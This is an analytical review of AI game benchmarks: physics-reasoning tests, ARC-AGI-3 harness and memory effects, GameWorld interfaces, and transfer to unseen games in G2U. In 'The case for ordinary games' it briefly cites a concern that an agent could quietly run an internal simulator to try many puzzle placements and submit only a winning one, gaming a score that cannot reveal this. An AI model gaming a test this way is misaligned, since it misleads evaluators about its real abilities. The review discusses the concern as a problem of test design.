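The new videos also have realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer, so V-JEPA's 98% on the old test may still reflect physical understanding. V-JEPA typically processes three or four seconds at a time, while the new videos last about ten. It may have learned that hidden objects continue to exist but not retained the information that one was there. Bordes and colleagues also consider memory a likely cause. Repeating each scene with objects hidden for shorter and longer periods would help to distinguish a memory limit from a failure to learn that hidden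 objects still exist.

### DeepPHY: describing physics and using it

A vision-language model may be able to recite the laws of motion but not to knock over a tower. Xu, Bu and colleagues tested 17 such models in six physics environments, including PHYRE and I-PHYRE, for *DeepPHY* (AAAI 2026). They tried to make perception and control easy so that the scores would depend mainly on physical reasoning. In several environments they labelled the objects with numbers, and they replaced fine control with short commands or a limited set of choices. In PHYRE, for instance, a model chooses one of 25 squares and one of five ball sizes.

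The table shows success rates when the models had only to choose an action. The PHYRE and I-PHYRE figures allow ten attempts.

| Environment | Form of the action | Random | Best model | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | A square and a ball size | 7.6% | 23.1% | Not given |
| I-PHYRE | A list of blocks and removal times | 62.5% | 81.7% | Not given |
| Kinetix, hardest tasks without labels | A number for each motor or thruster | 10.8% | 11.5% | Not given |
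| Pooltool (billiards) | Shot speed and type of spin | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
| *Angry Birds* | Angle and power of a slingshot | 17.6% | 41.2% | 64.7% |
| *Cut the Rope* | Commands such as cutting a numbered rope | 11.4% | 26.1% | 41.4% |

The random scores are needed to interpret the others. In I-PHYRE, removing blocks at random succeeds 62.5% of the time, so a success rate of 81.7% is less impressive than it sounds. The difference is clearer on the first attempt alone, where OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 39.2% of games and random play in 20.5%.

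GPT-4o-mini's perfect billiards score is the most misleading. The model sent the ball along the most direct path at maximum power and did not use spin. The balls started in the same positions every time and the model always gave the same answer, so a shot that happened to work once worked in every trial. Xu and colleagues rightly do not treat the score as evidence of understanding. A few random changes to the starting positions would have exposed the problem.

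To compare describing physics with using it, Xu and colleagues also ran a version in which the model had to predict what its action would do. This might have helped models that had useful physical knowledge but were failing to apply it. In PHYRE, it helped some of the weaker models, such as Claude Opus 4, which rose from 7.2% to 13.3%, but o3 fell from 23.1% to 21.4%. In I-PHYRE, Opus 4 fell from 71.7% to 51.3%. The researchers found that models could describe the right outcome and still choose an action that didn't produce it, and they conclude that the models' understanding is largely descriptive.

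The scores support the practical part of this conclusion, that these models could not reliably turn their knowledge into successful actions. It is less clear whether the models could predict physical events. A model that writes "the red ball will push the green ball into the blue one" may only be restating the goal. A better test would give the model someone else's placement, good or bad, and ask where the balls will end up. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (2020) did something similar with PHYRE, measuring prediction accuracy separately from whether the action solved the puzzle.

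The models tested in DeepPHY date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are little evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. The method of comparing description with action can still be used to test these newer models.

### Animal-AI and patterns of success

Psychologists who study animals have long had to rule out simpler explanations for clever behaviour. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual laboratory based on these psychologists' experiments. The agent takes the animal's place in a walled arena and must reach rewards, which stand in for food, before time runs out. The environment includes 900 tasks on skills such as spatial reasoning and tool use, and about 12,000 more on object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist.

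In one of these tasks, the agent is held still while it watches a green ball drop behind a wall, so that it can't chase the ball while the ball is visible. The agent can then go and look for it. But an agent that always turns left will also find the ball whenever it is on the left, and an agent that understands where the ball went may still fail because it gets stuck on a ramp. Researchers therefore need many versions of the task, with the ball on different sides, in plain view, or behind obstacles of varying difficulty.

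Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, used such variations to infer separate abilities. They took 69 simple tasks from an Animal-AI competition and the results of 68 entrants whose designs they didn't know. Leaving out some details, their model of success is

chance of success ≈ f(navigation − distance) × f(vision − smallness)

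Here f turns the difference between an agent's ability and the task's demand into a number between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies the two numbers because an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from navigating well. The full model also accounts for rewards behind the agent, a preference for one side, and random variation.

Suppose two agents each succeed 45% of the time when the reward is small and distant. The first has an ability of 0.9 for navigation and 0.5 for vision, and the second has the reverse. Enlarging the reward will help the first agent much more, while moving it closer will help the second more. The pattern of successes across tasks reveals this difference, which an average could hide.

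The two abilities tended to rise together across the 68 entrants, whose success rates ranged from 4% to 99%. Among middling agents, though, Burden and colleagues found some with clearly different strengths. Unlike factor analysis, their method doesn't need a large population of agents, so it could suit G2U, which has 12 distinct methods. But it can only find abilities that the researchers put into the model. Their model has no term for reaction speed, so a slow agent would probably look like a poor navigator or an erratic one.

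### One falling block in three kinds of test

Suppose a block rests on a shelf in a platform game. When the character walks underneath, the shelf slides away and the block falls. Three agents die there every time. The first doesn't notice the block, the second sees it but doesn't expect it to fall, and the third expects it to fall but moves too late. All three may get the same survival score, which counts the steps before death.

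In a puzzle version, the player has to place one ball so that it knocks the block off the shelf and onto a switch. The slow agent can solve this because there is no time limit, but the other two will do no better than chance. If the researchers give the agents a list of the objects and their positions, as Li and colleagues did, the agent that overlooked the block can solve it too.

A surprise test would need four videos, in which the shelf either slides away or stays and the block either falls or doesn't. Two of the videos are impossible, because a block can't hang in the air without a shelf or fall through a solid one. The slow agent should find both impossible videos surprising. The other two agents won't, one because it hasn't noticed the block and the other because it doesn't know that unsupported blocks fall.

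| The agent's problem | Survival | Puzzle from an image | Puzzle with a list of objects | Surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't see the block | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Doesn't expect it to fall | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Moves too late | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

No single column distinguishes all three problems, but the two puzzles together do. Results from real agents would be less tidy, since most of them see some blocks and misjudge others. An agent might also fail both puzzles because it never thinks of using the ball to push the block, just as people overlooked the easy solution in the Virtual Tools game. The surprise test is useful in that case because it doesn't require a plan.

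Success can be just as ambiguous. An agent may survive because it never goes near the shelf or because it has memorised when to jump. It may solve the puzzle by trying placements until one works.

### The case for ordinary games

Bakhtin and colleagues foresaw that an agent could solve PHYRE by running a copy of the simulator internally, testing thousands of placements, and submitting only one that worked. They discourage this as contrary to the spirit of the test, but no one can detect it from the score. This kind of search is much harder in an ordinary action game, because the agent can't try a hundred jumps over the same pit unless the researchers let it rewind the game.

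The puzzles are also narrow. PHYRE has a few kinds of rigid object and no water, rope or moving enemies. G2U's games include many more situations, so an agent that copes with most of them has shown robustness that puzzle scores can't establish.

Physical intuition has to be fast, so dodging a block in a real-time game is better evidence of it than solving an untimed puzzle, provided researchers can rule out memorised timing and idling as explanations. Ordinary games are the better test of whether an agent can use its physical understanding under pressure, but researchers can learn more from the puzzles about why it fails.

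### Do survival scores agree with these tests?

These tests could supply the convergent evidence that G2U's survival score lacks, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Bordes and colleagues compare their results with survival in ordinary games. Published scores don't allow that comparison either, because IntPhys 2 and G2U share only two models, GPT-4o and V-JEPA 2, which is too few to establish a correlation. The V-JEPA 2 player in G2U also had to learn how to choose actions, which the surprise test doesn't require.

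A proper study would start with two sets of games. In the first, falling or flying objects would cause most deaths, and an idle character would die quickly. In the second, most deaths would have other causes, such as starvation. The researchers would make puzzles and surprise videos with the games' own graphics. They would separately measure whether each agent could point to the dangerous object and how quickly it could press a button after a signal.

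Survival in the first set of games would be good evidence of physical intuition if agents that were better at physical prediction still survived longer after controlling for eyesight and reaction speed, and if this link were much stronger there than in the second set. An equally strong link in both sets would suggest that some agents are just better at everything.

G2U has too few independent methods for a reliable correlation analysis. With 12 methods, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Researchers would need about 29 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and more to control for eyesight and reaction speed.

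Researchers could get stronger evidence from fewer agents by interfering with one ability at a time. For example, they could add errors about falling objects to the predictions IPR uses to choose its actions, and leave its vision and controls alone. If IPR then died sooner in games with falling blocks but lasted as long as before in the others, its survival in the falling-block games must have depended on predicting how things fall.

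## The same model under different interfaces

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the 55 unpublished games in ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set. The model's best score was 62.7% in the first harness and 99.9% in the second. The harnesses differed mainly in memory, since the first let Astra keep only the notes it chose to write down, while the second preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next.

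The interface is everything between an agent and a game, and the harness supplies much of it. Researchers can vary five parts of the interface: the observation (what the agent sees), the action set (the moves it can make), timing (whether the game waits for it), memory (what it keeps from earlier steps) and tools (other programs it can use, such as one that runs code). Some parts affect scores far more than others, and the effect of each depends on the game.

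### Memory in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the two harnesses Standard and Provider Adapter. The adapter preserves reasoning and also uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep using what it has learned. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Approximate Standard cost | Approximate adapter cost |
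|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

In the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score. With the adapter, all six scores were within about three points of one another. Whether long reasoning seems essential in these games or hardly seems to matter therefore depends on which interface a researcher uses.

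Astra unexpectedly did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort in the Standard harness. Perhaps without private reasoning it works out more in its notes, which the harness keeps, whereas at low effort it reasons privately and loses the result. The difference could also be due to chance.

ARC-AGI-3 penalises extra moves as well as unfinished levels, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed more levels. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%. But Astra seems to have left many games unfinished in the Standard harness. Across the public and semi-private games, it solved only 167 combinations of game and effort setting in both harnesses. The semi-private set alone has 330 combinations, and Astra solved nearly all of them with the adapter, so it must have failed to finish roughly half of them or more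 in the Standard harness.

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives semi-private scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a far longer game, using only images of the screen.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. Each image in ARC-AGI-3 has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see no more than about 42 images at a time.

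When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and it produced a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which would put the model at about a quarter of the human average before the change and about four-fifths after it.

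OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a larger difference. Neither comparison separates the effect of retained reasoning from that of compaction, because both settings changed together.

### Which harness is fairer?

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, but the model must decide what to write down. ARC Prize uses the Provider Adapter to test how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it.

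When OpenAI published its July result, ARC Prize replied that official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That policy is reasonable for a leaderboard, but the same interface can handicap two models to different degrees. A model trained to rely on its past reasoning loses more when the harness deletes that reasoning than a model trained to keep good notes.

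The results of December 4, 2026 suggest that the interface affects the ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with its adapter and 49.8% without it.

ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of models' scores, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. This is presumably its adapter score, because it is well above the 81.2% that Faisal reports for the Standard harness. If so, Claude leads GPT-6.2 by 11 points in one harness and trails it by two in the other, so which model is better at ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness.

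The *Results* table has one column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't label the harness. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points in under two months. The first score comes from the old official harness and the second from the adapter. The improvement is smaller but still large under more similar conditions. Scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in the provider-neutral harnesses and from 38.3% to 99.9% with retained reasoning, although the 38.3% is for the public games.

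The adapter is the more natural choice for a comparison with people, because it gives the model no information about the games and only lets it remember its own thoughts, as human players do. The Standard score also depends on how well the model can summarise a half-understood game for a reader who remembers none of it. Astra was good at this. Its note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the time, the character's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. A model that reasons well but writes poor notes could still fail, and the failure would look like a lack of goal-directed reasoning.

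### Tools

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

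Tools seem to help smaller models a lot. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, running on one graphics card for nine hours without internet access. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices, including reinforcement learning for one of the submissions, so the score doesn't measure the value of the files alone.

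Adding tools does not guarantee a high score. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a May 2026 entry with memory and code execution scored 5.2% on the public games. Another entry from the same month, which carried what it had learned across games and levels, scored 63.1%. Differences in the underlying models could explain some of the gap.

Tools can also change what the model observes. An entry by Tufa Labs that won a mid-competition prize plays by writing Python, and ARC Prize describes it as treating each game like an interactive coding problem. The harness converts the game state into Python variables, so the model gets a more convenient description of the game as well as the ability to compute.

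Writing a program that solves an unfamiliar maze is good evidence of goal-directed reasoning, since the agent has to work out what the program should achieve. But writing a program that simulates a bouncing ball is poor evidence of physical intuition, because the program calculates the ball's path and the model has had plenty of time to get the equations right.

### Text or images

People see ARC-AGI-3 as coloured squares, while the models in OpenAI's tests received each image as text. A model that reads numbers can't mistake one colour for another and has exact coordinates for every object. But it has to recognise shapes in a list of 4,096 values, which would be very hard for a person.

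Earlier models appear to have found text easier than images. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes in a comparison of game benchmarks that visual input worsens performance in BALROG, which has text and image versions of classic games. An agent that succeeds from text but fails from images may understand the game but misread the screen.

The text version can also remove part of the test. Suppose an agent reads that a falling block was at height 40, then 37, then 32. The block fell by three and then by five, so the agent can work out that it will probably fall by seven next, to 25. This is a correct physical prediction, but it takes only arithmetic. A player who sees an image has to find the block and judge its movement by eye.

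lmgame-Bench lets researchers look for such effects by switching added perception, memory and reasoning on and off separately. If a description of the board greatly improves a model's score, much of its trouble was in seeing the board. If only added memory helps, the model probably saw the board well enough but lost track of what had happened. Ouyang and colleagues cite lmgame-Bench as evidence of how sensitive models are to their prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's success at *Pokémon FireRed* suggests that newer models can get much further with images alone, but it isn't a comparison of the same model playing the same game with both kinds of input.

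### Key presses or named actions

GameWorld, Ouyang and colleagues' benchmark, has 34 browser games with five tasks each. They tested 13 models, some of them in two interfaces, for 18 model-interface pairs in total. In one interface, the model operates the mouse and keyboard, for example by clicking at specific coordinates. In the other, it selects named actions such as "jump", and a fixed program converts each name into the right key press. The game pauses while the model generates its next action, and each task allows 100 actions.

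Progress is the best result a model reaches during a task, on a scale from the starting score (0) to the target (100). Five models played through both interfaces:

| Model | Progress with mouse and keyboard | Progress with named actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3 | 39.3 |
| Seed-1.8 | 39.8 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 33.6 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8 | 30.6 |

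All the differences are under two points, and most are no larger than the normal variation between runs. When Ouyang and colleagues repeated the benchmark ten times with Qwen 235B and 30B, the standard deviation of overall progress was between 0.5 and 1.1 points. Averaged over those ten runs, the two interfaces differed by only 0.2 or 0.3 points.

The differences within genres are larger. With named actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 7.7 points more progress in puzzles, and Seed-1.8 made 5.7 points less in platform games. But Qwen3-VL-30B made 4.6 points more in platform games, so named actions don't seem to suit one genre more than another. The published success rates are also consistent with a single attempt at each task, in which case chance could account for much of these differences.

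Named actions may have helped so little because the prompts for both interfaces already explained the rules and controls. If the prompt already explains that the up arrow makes the character jump, naming the action "jump" adds little information. Names would probably matter much more in a game where the agent has to discover what each key does.

A model can lose some moves because of the output format. GameWorld ignores any reply that isn't a valid action, and 8.3% of GLM-4.6V's replies were invalid, mostly because they contained no usable command. Ouyang and colleagues explain that this often happens when the model reasons for too long and its reply is cut off. Qwen3-VL-30B's rate of invalid replies was 2.7% with named actions and below 0.1% with mouse and keyboard.

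These problems are small compared with the gap between the models and the two people who played under the same 100-action limit. The newcomer scored 64.1 and the practised player 82.6, while the best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 41.9. However, the models are older than those in ARC Prize's December results, and the human sample is only two computer-science students.

Memory also mattered much less in GameWorld than in ARC-AGI-3. Giving Qwen3-VL-235B a record of its last two rounds raised its progress from 30.0 to 30.6 with named actions and lowered it from 30.3 to 28.7 with mouse and keyboard. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a history of raw clicks distracts the model because it doesn't show what the clicks were for. The changes are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

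Two rounds is a very short memory, though, and a GameWorld prompt states the rules that an ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover. A GameWorld player who forgets how a door works can reread the prompt, but an ARC-AGI-3 player has to experiment with the door again, and every extra move lowers the score.

### Does the game wait?

Pausing lets a slow model play as if it could react instantly. In GameWorld, an action usually lasts 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, and then the game pauses until the next one. If a block takes one second to fall, the model has two to five chances to move out of the way, however long it thinks.

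In real time with mouse and keyboard, Qwen3-VL-30B took 2.4 seconds per step and Qwen3-VL-235B took 6.2, so the game character could die before either model first replied. Ouyang and colleagues report that slow responses are the main cause of real-time failures in VideoGameBench, a set of 23 games, which is why that benchmark also has a paused version.

Surprisingly, the Qwen models did slightly better in GameWorld's real-time version than in the paused one:

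| Model, with mouse and keyboard | Progress when paused | Progress in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8 | 33.0 |

This doesn't mean that time pressure helped, because the real-time version also gives the model more game time. Both versions allow 100 actions, but only the real-time version keeps running between actions. A hundred actions take between 20 and 50 seconds of game time when the game pauses, and more than ten minutes for Qwen3-VL-235B when it doesn't. In a game whose character runs forward by itself, the character can progress during that extra time without any skill from the model. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores. To measure how much slow thinking lowers scores, researchers would have to run both versions for the same amount of game time.

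A real-time score also depends on the computers that run the model. If a provider installed faster chips, its model might dodge more blocks without having learned anything about how they fall. But pausing the game removes the time pressure that a test of physical intuition needs. A useful compromise would be to give every agent the same short thinking time, measured on stated hardware, and report its paused score alongside.

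### What Atari researchers learned about settings

Atari researchers faced these issues long before language models played games. Most of their agents use frame skip, in which the console repeats each action the agent chooses for several frames. Atari games run at about 60 frames a second, so an agent that acts every fourth frame makes about 15 decisions a second. A larger skip puts fewer decisions between an action and its reward, but it also makes precise movements harder.

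In the published 2018 version of their review of Atari testing, Machado and colleagues recommended "sticky actions" to stop agents from memorising button presses. At each step, there is a 25% chance that the console repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. An agent that has memorised when to jump soon ends up in the wrong place, while an agent that watches the screen can correct the error. They demonstrated this with the Brute, a simple program that searches for a good sequence of actions and ignores the screen. It did well on some games in their ordinary, predictable form but very badly with sticky actions.

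Machado and colleagues also objected to giving an agent a signal whenever it loses a life. Many researchers had ended a training episode at that point, even though the game continued. With the signal, the agent doesn't have to learn from the consequences that losing a life is bad. Machado and colleagues recommended ending an episode only when the game is over. They also preferred to give agents all 18 joystick actions in every game, rather than only the ones that have an effect in that game.

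The life-loss signal is especially important in a test of survival because it directly helps the agent with the skill being tested. In GameWorld, by contrast, the task restarts after a fatal mistake, and the agent keeps its best progress and plays on until it has used its 100 actions. This prevents one early mistake from ruining a run, but a reckless agent also loses little by dying.

### The players in G2U get different help

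In G2U's main comparison, the families of agents differ in their interfaces as well as in how they work. The supplement to *IPR-1* describes the help each gets with a particular game:

| Player | Help specific to the game |
|---|---|
| Prompted vision-language models | Written rules and goals, and the meaning of each button |
| PPO and DQN | Reward during training, and an ID that identifies the game |
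| DreamerV3 | Reward during training, and a separate decision-making part for each game |
| Imitation agents | Recordings of people playing |
| IPR | Human recordings, reward, a written goal, and a table that converts its action codes into the game's controls |

The game ID helps PPO and DQN because a second network uses it to generate the weights of the network that plays. The agent can therefore behave almost like a different specialist in each game, and it never has to work out which game it is playing. A prompted model, by contrast, gets the rules in words but has no practice.

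IPR chooses an action code, and a table turns that code into key presses. Zhang and colleagues learned a separate table for each game from human play and short calibration runs. This gives IPR a large advantage over an agent that has to find the right button itself. If IPR jumps at the right moment, we can credit its model with choosing to jump, but not with working out which button to press.

The *Bill & Ted* prompt makes the contrast worse because it contradicts itself. It lists A as the jump button but uses B in its examples of jumping. The reply template also uses B, so a model that copied it would attack or sprint instead of jumping. Zhang and colleagues used the same template for all prompted models, so an error like this could hurt the performance of all of them without affecting PPO or IPR.

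Prompted models may also have been unable to carry their plans from one step to the next. At every step they must write a thought, a memory note and an action. The supplement describes the memory as "persistent long-horizon notes", but says that the thought and memory fields are only logged and "do not affect control". Each prompt includes a brief history of recent actions. If that history leaves out the notes, GPT-5 had to start afresh with each move, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the old ARC-AGI-3 harness.

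Some agents also see more of the game's motion than others. ACT, one of the two imitation agents, receives the last four frames. The other, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, receives only the current frame and no history, so in many games it can't tell whether a ball is rising or falling. If it walks into the ball, it may do so because its interface doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

Timing in G2U favours slow agents. In *Portal 2*, *Astroneer* and Minecraft, the game advances one step only after the agent acts. The emulators that run the console games normally work the same way. This is fair to large models, but it means a good survival score doesn't show that an agent could anticipate danger quickly enough to survive in real time.

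These differences don't all favour the same agent. Written rules help GPT-5, but losing its notes would hurt it. IPR doesn't have to learn the controls because it has a table. The comparison can show which complete system did best, but not that IPR's model understands physics better than GPT-5 does. Zhang and colleagues could reduce these differences by correcting the prompts, returning the notes, and letting GPT-5 choose from named actions with a tested conversion to buttons.

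### What a fair comparison has to fix or report

No interface suits every agent. PPO can't read instructions, and a prompted model can't benefit from a reward it receives after the test. Researchers can still hold many conditions constant and publish the rest:

| Part of the interface | Keep the same where possible | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Images or text, and the number of past frames | Any labels, object positions or written rules |
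| Action set | Available moves and how long each lasts | Who worked out the controls, and how many replies were invalid |
| Timing | Total game time and number of decisions | Whether the game pauses, and seconds per decision |
| Memory | Access to past observations and to the agent's own reasoning | What the harness deletes or summarises, and when |
| Tools | Access to code, search and simulators | Programs supplied by people, and the cost of running them |

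The full prompts should be public so that readers can spot errors like the wrong button in the *Bill & Ted* example. Evaluators should also explain the differences in conditions when they compare a model that gets one still frame with a person who has practised the controls and sees a moving picture.

It also helps to test each model in more than one interface, as ARC Prize now does. If one model leads in all of them, its lead probably doesn't depend on the harness. If the order changes, as it seems to have done for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, anyone who claims that one is better has to say in which harness.

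The right settings depend on the ability being tested. To test goal-directed reasoning, researchers can pause the game and let the agent keep its earlier thoughts, because slow reactions and forced forgetting would obscure its plans. A test of physical intuition should limit thinking time, show the motion in images, and leave out any description of how a projectile will fly.

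## Performance on games never seen in training

An agent that has practised a game for millions of steps may have learned when to jump in each corridor without learning much about how jumping works. Memorized button presses help little in a game it has never played, so a good score there is evidence that the agent learned something more general. It may have learned how things fall, or only that pressing the right arrow usually leads to progress and that touching enemies is usually fatal.

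How much such a test shows depends on what is new. Researchers call a game "unseen" in at least four situations:

| What is unseen | Example | What the agent can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| A level | Another stage of *Sonic* | The rules, controls and graphics it has practised |
| A title in a known genre | A scrolling shooter, after practice on twenty others | The conventions of the genre |
| A mechanic | A suction tool, for an agent that has used only axes and drills | General habits, such as reading hints on the screen |
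| A game absent from all pretraining text and video | A game that its makers have never released | Whatever it knows about similar games |

Whether a game is absent from pretraining depends on the agent's training data, not the game's design, so this kind of novelty can occur with any of the others. A *Tetris* clone written yesterday isn't in any training data, but a player who knows *Tetris* has almost nothing to learn from it.

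### New levels of a familiar game

Stable-Retro, the library that runs G2U's retro titles, is based on Gym Retro, OpenAI's platform for emulated console games. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) explains that Gym Retro's games come with save states, snapshots of the console that can start an agent at the beginning of any level. This made it easy to keep some levels out of training. The paper's benchmark, the basis of a contest that year, split the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into training and test sets. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents struggled to generalise from the few training levels available, and progress was hard to measure.

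CoinRun and Procgen solved the shortage of levels by generating them with a program. The gap between scores on training and test levels shrank as the number of training levels grew, although in CoinRun it never fully closed. But new levels keep the same rules, and agents can fail when the rules change even slightly. Luo and colleagues mention experiments in which Atari agents failed when the same game ran in a different mode.

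Some recent agents are still tested only on the games they were trained on. In *APPRENTICE*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on nine browser games and tested it on the same games with new random seeds. It succeeded in 57.8% of episodes, compared with 18.1% for the best of four much larger models that had no such training. The new seeds make it unlikely that the agent had memorised particular runs. Zhou and colleagues leave tests on unseen games to future work.

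### G2U's held-out titles

In a more ambitious test, Zhang and colleagues set some games aside in *IPR-1* and trained separate versions of IPR on growing subsets of the rest, from tens of games to several hundred. Each subset had about the same mix of physics, causal structure, controls and genres. They then tested every version on the held-out games without further training. Survival, curiosity and utility scores all rose with the number of training games, and the relative gains were largest when that number was small.

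They conclude that IPR carries over physical and causal expectations instead of memorising appearances or controls. The rising scores suggest that something carried over, but the experiment had no comparison agent trained on the same subsets. If an ordinary imitation agent had improved just as fast, the improvement would be due to the training games rather than to IPR's use of prediction.

A smaller experiment partly fills this gap. According to its supplement, *IPR-1* compared seven variants of Qwen3-VL-8B using 200 training games and 20 validation games that no variant had trained on. If the published scores come from those 20 games, IPR improves on the untrained model at all three levels in new games, with curiosity rising from 2.14 to 2.77 and utility from 0.89 to 1.34. But PPO, which uses no world model, gains more than IPR in survival, the level that Zhang and colleagues associate with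 physical intuition.

The details of the main transfer experiment are less clear. The main text gives 50 held-out titles, but the supplement gives "20 titles by default" and also averages over "all 50 games". With 20 games instead of 50, the uncertainty from the choice of games would be about 1.6 times as large. The supplement also lists 512 action codes for this experiment instead of IPR's usual 256. In a separate test of codebook sizes, only about two of the 512 codes (0.4%) were in regular use, compared with about 27 of the 256. The 512 may be a typo, but if not, these agents had a much poorer set of actions than the IPR in the main results.

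It is also unclear how the agent's actions were converted into button presses in the held-out games, since IPR normally relies on a separate table of controls for each game. According to the supplement, these games had no calibration and reused "the same" system for converting action codes into button presses. If each held-out game had its own table, someone had already worked out its controls for the agent. If the agent used a table from another game, the code for jumping might have triggered an attack instead.

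Most of the test probably measures performance on new titles in known genres. The training subsets were matched to the full collection, so a held-out shooter probably has many similar games in the training set. The description of the split also includes no rule for keeping sequels and ports on the same side, so an agent could train on *Space Harrier* for one console and be tested on another console's version as an unseen game.

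In a separate test of prediction, Zhang and colleagues trained a world model on about 200 games and had it predict the next frame's features, first in those games and then in ten others. With IPR's action codes as input, the mean squared error roughly doubled, from 0.0204 to 0.0403. On the new games, the error was 0.0430 with raw button presses and 0.0418 with written action labels. The codes had a slightly lower error than either alternative, but they did worst of the three on another error measure in the same table. They may also have benefited from earlier exposure to the ten test games, because the supplement describes training the codes on the entire collection, which would include those games.

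### More games or more data?

When Zhang and colleagues added games to IPR's training, they also added more recordings and more practice. In the supplement, they attribute the improvement to "the amount and diversity" of experience. To separate the effect of amount from that of diversity, researchers could train one agent on 50 games for ten hours each and another on 500 games for one hour each.

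*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) reports an experiment on models that predict the next image in games made of coloured cells. The researchers trained nine models, varying either the number of games (from two to 20) or the number of recordings per game. They tested the models on five other games, after briefly training them further on 1,000 recorded steps of human play in those games. The share of changed cells predicted wrongly fell from 35.2% to 31.5% as the number of training games rose to eight, then levelled off. The share of images with any error kept falling up to 20 games. Using more than two recordings per game made little difference.

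Variety therefore seems to matter more than volume in these games, although the result comes from one training run per model and only five test games. Variety gave the models a better start at learning a new game, but before the further training, none of them predicted more than 3% of the new images perfectly.

Luo and colleagues describe a larger study that trained agents in 120 configurations. More data improved performance in the training worlds, while greater variety improved transfer to related worlds but helped much less in distant ones. Agents seemed to learn first how to use the interface, which helped in almost every world, and later about particular worlds, which helped only in those worlds and similar ones.

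This offers another explanation for the shape of IPR's results. If the first few dozen games mostly taught the agent to operate a controller, which is useful but isn't physical intuition, we would expect large early gains followed by smaller ones. The experiment that sorted G2U's games by physical mechanism doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it measured prediction rather than play.

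### NitroGen's head start

Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The videos showed a picture of the player's gamepad in a corner, so a program could read the button presses. Fifteen of the games have over 1,000 hours each and together make up more than a third of the total, so the training data is less varied than one might expect from the number of games.

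To test transfer, the researchers left a game out of the training data, then trained the finished model further on recordings of that game. They compared it with a network of the same design trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same computing budget. Across the two games tested this way, the average relative improvement over that network was 10% in a game with a slanted overhead view and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game, a genre much better represented in the training videos.

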